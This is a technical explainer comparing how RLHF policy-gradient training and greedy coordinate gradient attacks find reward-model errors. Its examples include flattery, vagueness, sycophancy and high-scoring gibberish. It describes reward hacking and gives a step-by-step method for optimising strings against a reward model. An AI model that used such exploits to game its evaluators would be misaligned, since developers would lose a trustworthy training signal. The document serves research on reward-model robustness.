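# Policy-gradient search and input-gradient attacks on reward models: which evaluator errors each can reach

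## Reward models and the two ways of searching them for high scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to track how good people would judge the response to be. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a reward model learns from their comparisons, and a language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model sometimes gives text a high score that it does not deserve.

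Reinforcement learning and input-gradient attacks can both find such text. Reinforcement learning finds it mostly by accident, because the language model being trained shifts towards whatever scores well. An input-gradient attack searches for it deliberately, using the reward model's derivatives to decide which words to change. The results can look very different, and there is more than one possible explanation for the difference.

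### From pairs of responses to a score

An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks one response as better. The usual way of turning many such choices into a score, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons in which every item has a hidden strength and the stronger item wins more often. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

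P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For one pair, that means lowering the loss

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ).

Suppose the network scores the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The gap is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the network gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 0.27, the loss rises to 1.31, and the update pushes the scores more strongly toward the annotator's preference.

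The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so a score of +30 means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The loss also covers only the responses in the dataset. For text unlike anything the annotators compared, the trained weights still produce a score, but no comparison has corrected it.

A reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into the score. Every step from the tokens' numerical representations to the score is differentiable, so anyone who has the weights can compute how the score would respond to a small change in any token's representation.

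### Training a policy on the score

The language model under training is called the policy, and it is best thought of as a probability distribution over responses given a prompt. RLHF changes the policy, π, so as to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

Here E is the average over prompts x from a training set and responses y that the policy itself writes. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it stood before this stage. KL divergence measures how far the two distributions have moved apart:

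KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ], averaged over responses y from π.

Log probabilities here are measured in nats, which use the natural logarithm. A response at −10 nats has probability e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. If a response has a log probability of −55 nats under the trained policy and −60 under the reference policy, it contributes 5 nats to the average, and with β set to 0.1 the penalty subtracts half a point from its reward. The penalty is therefore largest for a policy that often writes responses the reference policy would almost never write.

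The best possible policy under this objective has a known form, which Lambert derives:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Every response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward makes up for 10 nats of improbability. A halved β doubles that exchange rate, and a reward model with a wider spread of scores has the same effect, so a value of β says little without the scale of the scores beside it.

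The formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, but a real run has a finite number of samples and may not get there.

### Errors that read as language, and errors that do not

An evaluator is whatever supplies the score. Here it is a reward model, but a language model acting as judge can fill the same role. An evaluator error is an output whose score is higher than its real quality warrants. Real quality can't be observed directly, so researchers need a working test for these errors. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) look for a pair of responses that the reward model and a "gold" standard, either human annotators or a strong language model, rank in opposite orders. Two similar responses can pass that test by chance, so the researchers add a stricter version for experiments in which the gold standard is another reward model.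 The response must score above average on the reward model being tested and roughly two standard deviations below average on the gold model.

When a policy raises its score through errors like these instead of through better work, the result is reward hacking.

Some errors are fluent exploits, meaning they read as ordinary language. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example, with two answers to a query about how natural language processing researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions. The first answer discusses particular neural models and how to fine-tune them on ambiguous dialogues. The second has headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges" with almost no substance under any of them. Human judges preferred the first answer, but the preference model ranked the second higher.

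That example comes from a controlled comparison. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness), and four reward models scored both versions. For vagueness and for jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The human judgments on vagueness are weak evidence because they came from three of the paper's own authors, but outside annotators judged the jargon pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the cause in the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Training can apparently turn such a slight preference into a strong one.

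Agreeing with a mistaken user is another common fluent exploit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used prompts that contained a user's error and, for each one, compared 64 responses that agreed with the user to 64 that corrected the error. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Stated confidence can also raise scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which reward models scored an otherwise identical answer higher when it stated a higher numerical confidence.

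A human reader sees at once that a gibberish input is not meaningful text, so a high score for one is an evaluator error. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. The prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack produced repeated strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with scraps of several languages. The reward model gave this text +43.75 and a story by GPT-5 +30.63. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of about 13 points amounts to a prediction that about one judge in 500,000 would prefer the story.

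Many errors fall between these two. Bukharin and colleagues found one large reward model that tolerated nonsense in the middle of a long response, and another that gave high scores to responses with no punctuation.

### Two ways to search

RLHF uses policy-gradient search. For each prompt, the policy generates several responses and the reward model scores them. The update then makes responses that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely. After many rounds, the policy routinely generates high-scoring text. The update uses the reward model's scores but not its internals, so it would be the same if a person had assigned those scores.

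An input-gradient attack edits the text and leaves all weights fixed. The best-known version is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) summarises. The attack starts from an arbitrary string of fixed length, computes the gradient of a loss with respect to each token, and uses it to shortlist replacements at each position. It then runs the shortlisted strings through the network, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats the process. Against a reward model, the loss is the score with its sign reversed, and no step checks whether a person would write the resulting string.

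Policy gradients and input gradients are derivatives of different quantities. A policy gradient is based on how the probability of a sampled response changes with the policy's weights, while an input gradient measures how the evaluator's score changes with the text.

| | Policy-gradient search | Input-gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The policy's weights | The tokens of an input string |
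| What the searcher must know about the evaluator | Only the scores it returns (black-box access) | Its weights and derivatives (white-box access) |
| Where candidates come from | Whole responses that the current policy writes | Token swaps that the derivatives mark as promising |
| What the search produces | A policy that writes high-scoring responses | A particular high-scoring string |

Policy-gradient search can find gibberish as well as fluent exploits, so gibberish is not unique to input-gradient attacks. Lambert lists both verbose, confident-sounding answers and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score among the products of too much optimisation. He also describes badly over-optimised models that switch languages or emit strings of special characters. The "BrowserAnimationModule" response also came from reinforcement learning, in which Zhang and colleagues used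 only the reward model's scores, with no access to its weights or gradients.

In this report, an error is reachable by a search if that search would find it within a realistic budget. We ask which of a given reward model's errors each search can reach, and what determines this.

### Four reasons an error can stay unfound

A policy may go through a long RLHF run without ever writing a particular gibberish string. One possible explanation is that policy gradients cannot find gibberish, but there are three others, with different practical consequences.

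The search method may indeed be at fault. A policy learns from the scores of responses it has written, and each score is one number for a whole response. An input gradient gives a rough estimate of how the score would change for every possible token swap at every position at once. An input-gradient search could therefore find an error that a policy-gradient search misses, even if both began from the same text.

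The policy may also miss an error because of its starting distribution, the set of responses it is likely to write when training begins. A response with a log-probability of −10 nats turns up about once in 22,000 samples. At −100 nats it would take around 10^43 samples, which is too many to draw. Training can still make such a response likely if a chain of intermediate responses leads to it, each scoring a little better than the last. Without that chain, the policy never samples the response, so its reward cannot affect training. Fluent exploits are easier to reach because they are more likely from the start. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features because they already appear often in text by language models.

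The result of Zhang and colleagues bears on both explanations. They trained their attacker with a standard policy-gradient method, so that kind of update can reach gibberish under some conditions. However, their setup was unusual in two ways. They applied a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary to the attacker's output before passing it to the reward model, which turned ordinary sentences into nonsense, and they switched off the KL penalty. Because they made both changes together, their result does not show which one mattered.

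The KL penalty is a separate obstacle, because it can outweigh the reward from an error even after a policy has found it. In the formula for the best policy, at β = 0.1, the 13-point gap between the gibberish and the GPT-5 story offsets 131 nats of log-probability. The best policy would therefore give the gibberish a higher probability than the story unless the gibberish is more than 131 nats less likely under the reference policy. A dozen random tokens would be enough to exceed that threshold, since each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 lowers the log-probability by about 11.5 nats.

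How well the penalty protects depends on how the errors are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if very large errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution), relaxing the penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful. If very large errors are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model they started from, even with the penalty. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed. The theorem is about the best policies, so it does not show what a particular training run will find.

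Finally, the reward model may not have the error at all. Most gibberish, for example, scores badly. When Zhang and colleagues fed random tokens to the same Skywork model, the average score was −3.42, compared with +17.48 for GPT-5's answers, and no random string outscored the answer it was paired with. Errors also differ between reward models. Attacks that Bukharin and colleagues developed against one of their two Nemotron reward models did not transfer to the other. An experiment that runs reinforcement learning on one reward model and a gradient attack on another is therefore weak evidence about the searches themselves.

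Retraining can also remove errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on extra pairs in which the vague version always lost, and the models' disagreement with human judges over vagueness fell by about 23 percentage points.

This last explanation is easy to check for a known string by giving the string to the reward model and looking at the score. Unknown strings can't be checked this way, and a failed search is weak evidence that there are no errors to find. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds of attacking a reward model and retraining it on what they found, because their attack no longer worked. The reward model may have become sound, or their attack may have been unable to reach the remaining errors.

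## What a policy-gradient update can learn from sampled outputs

A policy-gradient update estimates how to change the policy's weights to raise the average score over all the responses the policy might write. There are too many possible responses to list, so policy-gradient methods sample some of them and apply a short identity from calculus. The same identity limits what the policy can learn about the reward model.

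### Where the evaluator enters the calculation

Take a single prompt x. Write θ for the policy's weights and π_θ(y|x) for the probability of response y. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · r(x, y).

To improve the policy, we need the derivative of J with respect to θ. The reward model's weights stay fixed during training, so the score of a given text doesn't depend on θ. Only the probabilities do:

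∇J = Σ_y r(x, y) · ∇π_θ(y|x).

Sampling cannot estimate this sum as it stands, because the terms ∇π_θ are not probabilities. However, the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, which rearranges to ∇π = π · ∇log π. Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) ].

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses. To estimate it, the training program samples responses, gets a score for each, multiplies each score by the direction in weight space that would make that response more likely, and averages the results.

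Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, call this the score-function estimator. "Score function" is the statistical term for ∇log π, not a reward model's score. They note that the estimator "only requires sample values f(x)", where f is the quantity being averaged. It therefore works when f has jumps and when x is discrete, as text is. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) adds that f can be a black box such as a physical simulator.

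These steps don't use the derivative of the reward with respect to the text. If two reward models give the sampled responses identical scores, they produce identical updates, even if changing one token would expose a large error in only one of them.

Schulman and colleagues compare this with the pathwise derivative, which does use the slope of f and usually gives a less noisy estimate. The pathwise derivative needs a differentiable path from the weights to the output, and choosing a discrete token breaks that path. A later section covers training methods that restore it.

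The score-function estimate is noisy, but there is a simple way to reduce the noise. The probabilities always sum to one, so their derivatives sum to zero, and E[∇log π] = 0. Subtracting a constant b from every reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

∇J = E[ (r(x, y) − b) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) ].

The average reward is a good choice for b, so the update compares each response's reward with the average. The difference r − b is the response's advantage. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation* also points out that the gradient is a covariance between the reward and ∇log π. When every response gets the same reward, the covariance is zero and the policy learns nothing.

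A language model writes one token at a time, so log π_θ(y|x) is a sum of one term per token. The update multiplies every term by the same advantage. If a 300-token answer scores well because of one flattering sentence, the update pushes up the probability of all 300 tokens. It takes many samples, some with flattery and some without, for the updates to favor the flattery specifically.

### PPO and GRPO

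Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, gets several updates out of each batch of samples. It keeps a copy of the policy that wrote the batch, π_old, and for each token computes the ratio ρ of the token's new probability to its old one. It then maximises the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where A is the advantage and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the given range with the nearest end of the range. Suppose ε is 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the ratio passes 1.2, so there is no incentive to push the probability further. For a negative advantage the incentive stops at 0.8.

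The evaluator affects this objective only through A. The clipping depends on the policy's own probabilities.

Clipping also slows the growth of rare tokens. If each batch raised a token's probability by a factor of 1.2, a token that started at one in a million would need about 76 batches to become near certain, and would have to be sampled in every one. This is a rough estimate, because clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability further but doesn't impose a hard limit.

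PPO normally estimates the advantage with a critic, a second network that learns to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group ) / ( standard deviation of the group ).

Suppose a group has eight responses, seven scoring 1 and one scoring 1.5. The mean is 1.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.165. The response scoring 1.5 gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38.

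Now suppose the high scorer had received 10 instead of 1.5. The mean rises to 2.125 and the standard deviation to about 2.98, so the advantage is again +2.65. When one response outscores seven equal ones, its advantage is always the square root of 7, however large the gap. So GRPO reinforces a very large evaluator error that is sampled once no more strongly than a mild one.

If all eight responses score 1, every numerator is zero and so is the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) gives a version of the formula with a small positive constant to prevent division by zero. Every advantage is then 0, so the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. This is common when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) observes that most attempts at hard problems get 0. The group then offers little guidance.

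Reward models return finely graded scores, so exact ties, which give every response zero advantage, are less common. Near-ties have a small standard deviation, which Lambert points out makes the advantages larger. If seven responses score 1.00 and the eighth scores 1.01, the eighth still gets an advantage of +2.65, so a trivial quirk in the reward model can produce a full-sized update.

The KL penalty does not change the evaluator's role either. GRPO usually adds the penalty directly to the loss, while PPO subtracts it from the reward, but both penalties compare the probabilities of two policies. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO for their gibberish attack.

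### Three possible answers to one prompt

A small example shows how much the starting probabilities matter. Suppose a policy has only three possible answers to a prompt, and a table holds one adjustable number, a logit, for each. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ_z exp(θ_z).

A change in one logit affects all the probabilities, because they have to sum to one. The derivative of π(z) with respect to θ_y is π(y)(1 − π(y)) when z and y are the same answer, and −π(z)π(y) when they are not. Putting these into the derivative of the expected reward gives

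∂J/∂θ_y = π(y) · r(y) − π(y) · Σ_z π(z) · r(z) = π(y) · ( r(y) − r̄ ),

where r̄ is the mean reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, build their analysis on the same formula. The first factor, π(y), is the important one here. An answer's reward counts only in proportion to how likely the answer already is.

Suppose the three answers are an ordinary one, a flattering one that the reward model overrates slightly, and a gibberish string that it overrates enormously. The mean reward is 1.05.

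| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 1 | −0.045 |
| Flattering | just under 0.10 | 1.5 | +0.045 |
| Gibberish | 0.000000001 | 10 | +0.000000009 |

The gibberish scores almost 9 points above the mean and the flattering answer scores only 0.45 above it, yet the push towards the flattering answer is about five million times stronger. After a hundred steps at a step size of one, the gibberish's logit would have risen by about a millionth. It needs to rise by about 20 relative to the other logits before the gibberish becomes common.

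The probability of the gibberish falls at first, even though it has by far the highest reward, because the rise in the flattering answer's logit lowers the probability of everything else. If the policy follows the exact gradient until the flattering answer reaches 99%, the gibberish drops from one in a billion to about one in three billion.

Exact gradients overstate what a real run can learn, because they require the score of every possible answer and a real run has only the scores of its samples. Zhang and colleagues used 64 prompts per step with eight responses each, or 512 samples. At that rate, a policy would produce the gibberish about once in two million steps. In every other step, the table receives no information about it. If the baseline is the average of the sampled rewards, the estimated gradient on the logit of an unsampled answer is exactly zero.

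Even if a gibberish response were sampled once, the update would barely change its probability. In a batch of 512, with the mean reward subtracted from each reward and a step size of one, its logit would rise by about 0.017. The response would become less than 2% more likely, and sampling it again would still take about two million steps.

### The KL-penalised optimum

As derived earlier, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). With only three answers, we can calculate this policy directly.

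At β = 0.1, the gibberish gets a weight of 10⁻⁹ · e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10³⁴. The flattering answer's weight is 0.1 · e¹⁵, about 327,000, and the ordinary answer's is 0.9 · e¹⁰, about 20,000. The best policy therefore writes gibberish almost every time. At β = 1, the weights are about 0.00002 for the gibberish, 0.45 for the flattering answer and 2.4 for the ordinary answer, so the best policy almost never writes gibberish.

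| β | Ordinary | Flattering | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.0008% |
| 0.5 | 72.7% | 22.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.4 | 12.6% | 4.9% | 82.6% |
| 0.1 | about 0% | about 0% | about 100% |

The switch is abrupt. Between β = 0.5 and β = 0.4 the gibberish goes from a rarity to the usual answer.

At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so the KL divergence between them and its gradient are both zero. The first update is therefore the same at β = 0.1 as at β = 1, although the two objectives have almost opposite optima.

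Later updates do differ, but only over answers that the policy samples. A run at β = 0.1 that never produced the gibberish would settle at about 94% flattering and 6% ordinary answers, with an average reward of 1.47. The best policy for this objective has an average reward of almost 10. So a run can look finished, with a stable reward and a modest KL divergence, and be far from that optimum.

If the penalty coefficient β is high enough, the optimum excludes the gibberish, and even a better search would not lead the policy to it. If β is low, the policy avoids the gibberish only because training has not reached it, and more samples, a different starting policy or a chance intermediate step could change that.

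### Shared weights and stepwise paths

A language model is not a table. It has no separate logit for each complete response, and the same weights help determine the probability of every token in every response. When an update raises the probability of a sampled response y, it also changes the probability of other responses y′. For a small step of size η, the change is approximately

change in log π(y′|x) ≈ η · A(y) · [ ∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y′|x) ],

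where the product in brackets is large when the same weight changes would make both responses more likely. If an answer that opens with a compliment scores well, the update probably makes compliments more likely in answers that the policy has never written, including answers to other prompts.

A policy can therefore reach a response that it would practically never have sampled at the start. Suppose an error requires three unusual tokens in a row, each with a probability of one in a thousand given the tokens before it. The sequence has a probability of one in a billion, the same as the gibberish in the table.

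If the reward model raises the score only when all three odd tokens appear together, a run at 512 samples a step will again take about two million steps to sample such a response. If each odd token instead raises the score a little by itself, the policy can learn them one at a time. The first appears about once every two steps, and training makes it common. The second then starts to appear alongside it about once every two steps, and later the third does too. The policy reaches the one-in-a-billion response in stages that each require a one-in-a-thousand event.

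Such a path is easier to follow when each step along it raises the score. For example, a reward model with a slight bias toward longer answers gives a higher score for every extra sentence. A string that raises the score only when all of its tokens are in place is much harder to reach. Input-gradient attacks can produce such strings, but how improbable they are under a language model has to be measured.

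Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that some gibberish does have such a path. Random token strings scored badly against the Skywork reward model, but the trained policy averaged +43.78, and all 800 of its evaluated responses outscored GPT-5's reference answers. At 512 samples a step, picking the best of random strings would be very unlikely to produce similar scores. The policy must have found some responses that scored better than others and built on them. However, the scrambled vocabulary meant that it started out writing nonsense, and a policy that starts with ordinary prose might not find the same path.

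### Slow learning even with exact gradients

Several theoretical results suggest that policy gradients can be slow even when the learner knows every reward, so too few samples may not be the only obstacle.

Mei and colleagues show this with three actions that have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In one run, the policy starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, and after 100 exact-gradient steps it is close to the best policy. In the other run, they swap the first two probabilities, so the second-best action starts out more likely than the best. The policy first shifts toward the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. The probability of the best action falls before it rises, as it does for the gibberish above.

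The theorem guarantees that the policy's expected reward eventually approaches the maximum. After t steps, the shortfall is at most 1/(c² · t), where c is the lowest probability of the best action at any point during training. This guarantee is of little use when c is tiny. If c is one in a billion, the bound falls below 1 only after 10¹⁸ steps.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, prove a harsher result for tasks with many successive decisions. They construct a chain of situations with at most three actions in each, and a policy that starts with equal probabilities for all actions. The time to learn the right action in one situation is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed two places earlier. If an early situation takes 1,000 steps, the one two places later takes over 30,000, and the one two places after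 that takes more than five million. The total time grows faster than exponentially with the length of the chain, even with exact gradients.

That is a worst case built for the proof, and ordinary text generation may not resemble it. Still, it shows that a path of intermediate steps can exist and be far too slow to follow. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes the slowness to the best action's probability being close to zero, which also stalls progress in the three-answer example.

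Natural policy gradient removes that factor. When the policy is a table of logits, the update to each logit is proportional to the advantage alone. With exact rewards and a step size of one, this method would make the gibberish the most likely of the three answers in about three steps. But the update would still require the gibberish's reward, which sampling would not supply. For a language model, the full method also requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls impractical at that scale.

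### When the likely responses score alike

For language models, the most useful version of this theory concerns the spread of rewards. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for a single prompt

size of the gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3).

L is the length of the output in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the network's logits respond to its weights. The standard deviation is over responses that the policy would write. If it shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the bound shrinks by a factor of 100. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so the gradient can vanish even when much better responses exist.

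A rare error adds almost nothing to this spread. Suppose a policy gives the ordinary answer, which the reward model scores 1, nearly every time, and the gibberish, which it scores 10, once in a billion. The standard deviation is about 0.0003, so the gradient is close to what it would be if every output received the same score.

The researchers looked for this effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, there were many prompts for which the model's responses all got nearly the same low reward. PPO changed the rewards on these prompts less than on others. In NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and its later change in reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns directly from reference answers.

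These correlations could still reflect poor sampling, so Razin and colleagues (2024) also ran experiments without sampling, on classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not one of those the model had learned. On those examples, reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum.

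For a simplified linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning time grows at least as fast as 1/(standard deviation)². Supervised training time grows only with the logarithm of 1/(standard deviation). A tenfold drop in standard deviation makes the reinforcement learning bound a hundred times larger but adds only a fixed amount to the supervised one.

A short supervised phase solved the problem on the benchmark, but higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied output did not. On one dataset, fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled prompts, for 40% of the usual number of steps, let the later reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it got after a full supervised phase.

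The same remedy could presumably make an evaluator error reachable. A few supervised examples of an exploit would lead the policy to sample it, and reinforcement learning could then make it more frequent. The experiments did not test this, and they used small models and no reward models trained on human feedback.

Razin and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to the full RLHF objective, with its KL penalty. They proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound scales with the variance of the reward to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The variance depends on how much the reward model's scores differ across the policy's likely responses. Accuracy, as benchmarks usually measure it, depends only on whether the scores put responses in the right order, so training can be very slow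 even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly.

They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used a strong reward model in place of human judges. Five reward models trained on different mixtures of data had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. A sixth ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had compressed its scores to a variance of 0.11. After one pass through the prompts, variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward. The perfectly accurate reward model produced a smaller real improvement than the less accurate ones. With longer training, however, the real improvement under an inaccurate reward model levelled off earlier and could reverse as the policy exploited the reward model's errors.

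One of their proofs covers a case almost identical to the gibberish problem. It uses a reward model that gives the same low score to every output except one. Training is fast if the starting policy already writes that output reasonably often, but it can take arbitrarily long if the policy gives the output negligible probability, even when both policies start with the same true average quality. The high-scoring output in the proof is a good one, but the mathematics would be the same if its score were an evaluator error. Whether an error is reachable therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

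The theorems' minimum learning times apply to general language models, but their guarantees of fast learning assume a table with one logit per response. In that setting, the learning time can be as short as a constant divided by the target response's starting probability. A network with shared weights may learn faster through intermediate responses, but the theorems don't establish how often this happens.

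### The dispute over what the base model already contains

Researchers who use reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning and coding have argued over whether training produces solutions that the starting model would almost never sample, or mainly makes its existing solutions more frequent.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after training while varying the number of attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but with many attempts the base models caught up and then solved more problems. This suggests that training had mostly concentrated probability on solutions the base models could already produce. *ProRL* (2025) reported a different outcome after much longer training on a wider range of tasks. Its trained model solved some problems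 that the base model had failed in every attempt.

The two findings are compatible. A softmax policy gives every possible string some probability, so an output can be "beyond the base model" only in the sense that nobody drew enough samples to see it. Short training runs may mostly amplify outputs that are already fairly common, while longer runs may have time to build on intermediate successes. Razin and colleagues (2025) take the cautious view that policy gradients work only if the initial policy is already "somewhat competent".

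Evaluator errors may be easier to reach by small steps than correct solutions. A checker that marks only the final answer gives a nearly correct proof the same zero as a hopeless one. A reward model gives every response a graded score, so the policy can learn from the score differences between slightly flattering or slightly padded responses and others long before it writes an extreme example.

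## How a token-level gradient attack searches a reward model

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) improves a string one token at a time, guided by the reward model's derivatives. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to attack chatbots that refuse requests, but the search works with any differentiable loss. To attack a reward model, the searcher fixes the prompt x, edits the tokens of the response y, and uses −r(x, y) as the loss. Kwa and colleagues used a faster version of GCG to optimize a reward model's score, running 1,000 iterations on 133-token strings.

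### Taking a derivative with respect to a token

A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but a token can only be swapped for a different token, such as "dog" for "cat". To take a derivative anyway, GCG represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the token's own entry is 1 and the rest are 0.

A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers stored as one row of a large matrix E. *ADAPT* (2026), which uses GCG to find prompts that activate particular features inside a model, points out that this lookup gives the same result as multiplying the token's one-hot vector by E. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a derivative, so the program can treat the vector's 0s and 1s as adjustable numbers and calculate how the score depends on each of them.

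Let g be the derivative of the score with respect to the embedding at one position. Replacing token u with token v moves the embedding from E_u to E_v, so the estimated change in score is

(E_v − E_u) · g.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the estimate in this form. The estimate requires one forward pass to calculate the score and one backward pass to calculate the derivatives at every position. For a 20-token string and a vocabulary of 100,000, those two passes provide estimates for two million swaps. Measuring the same swaps exactly would take two million forward passes.

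The estimate is only first-order. It assumes that the slope of the score at the current token stays the same all the way to the new token. This assumption often fails because the two tokens' embeddings can be far apart.

### One round of the search

GCG uses the estimates to decide which swaps are worth testing. Each round has five steps:

1. Calculate the gradient at every editable position.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the highest estimated gain.
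3. Make B copies of the current string. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run all B candidates through the reward model to get their true scores.
5. Keep the candidate with the highest score and start again.

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), an open-source library of these search methods, lists the original settings as a 20-token string, a shortlist of 256 replacement tokens for each position, 512 candidates per round and 500 rounds. The shortlists together hold 5,120 of the two million possible swaps, and each round tests about a tenth of the shortlisted swaps. A full run scores 256,000 strings. The library's version took about an hour on one graphics processor with a 12-billion-parameter model.

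Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement learning run also scored 512 responses per step, but the policy wrote each one in full. GCG's 512 candidates each differ from the current string by at most one token.

The gradient does not have to be accurate, because the attack chooses among candidate swaps by their actual scores from the reward model. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore skips the backward pass and uses a predicted gradient. A bad prediction can fill the candidate list with poor swaps, but it doesn't change their scores.

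In the published algorithm, the highest-scoring candidate replaces the current string even if the current string scores higher, so the program needs to record the best string it has seen.

### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, a, b, c and d, with the one-number embeddings 0, 1, 3 and −2. A response has two tokens. If x is the embedding of the first and y the embedding of the second, the score is

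x + 2y − 0.5xy − 0.25y².

The xy term makes the value of each token depend on the other one. The y² term makes the score curve as y changes. There are only 16 possible responses, so we can list all their scores:

| First token | Second: a | Second: b | Second: c | Second: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1.75 | 3.75 | −5 |
| b | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 | −3 |
| c | 3 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| d | −2 | 0.75 | 4.75 | −9 |

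Instead of this table, a real search has only the score of the current string and the two slopes, which are 1 − 0.5y for the first token and 2 − 0.5x − 0.5y for the second.

The attack starts from (a, a), which scores 0. The slope is 1 at the first position and 2 at the second. For the first position, the estimated changes are +1 for b, +3 for c and −2 for d, all of which are exact. For the second position, they are +2, +6 and −4, while the true changes are +1.75, +3.75 and −5. The estimated order is correct, but these three estimates are too high because they leave out the curvature. Putting c second is the best swap by both estimated and true change, and it raises the score to 3.75.

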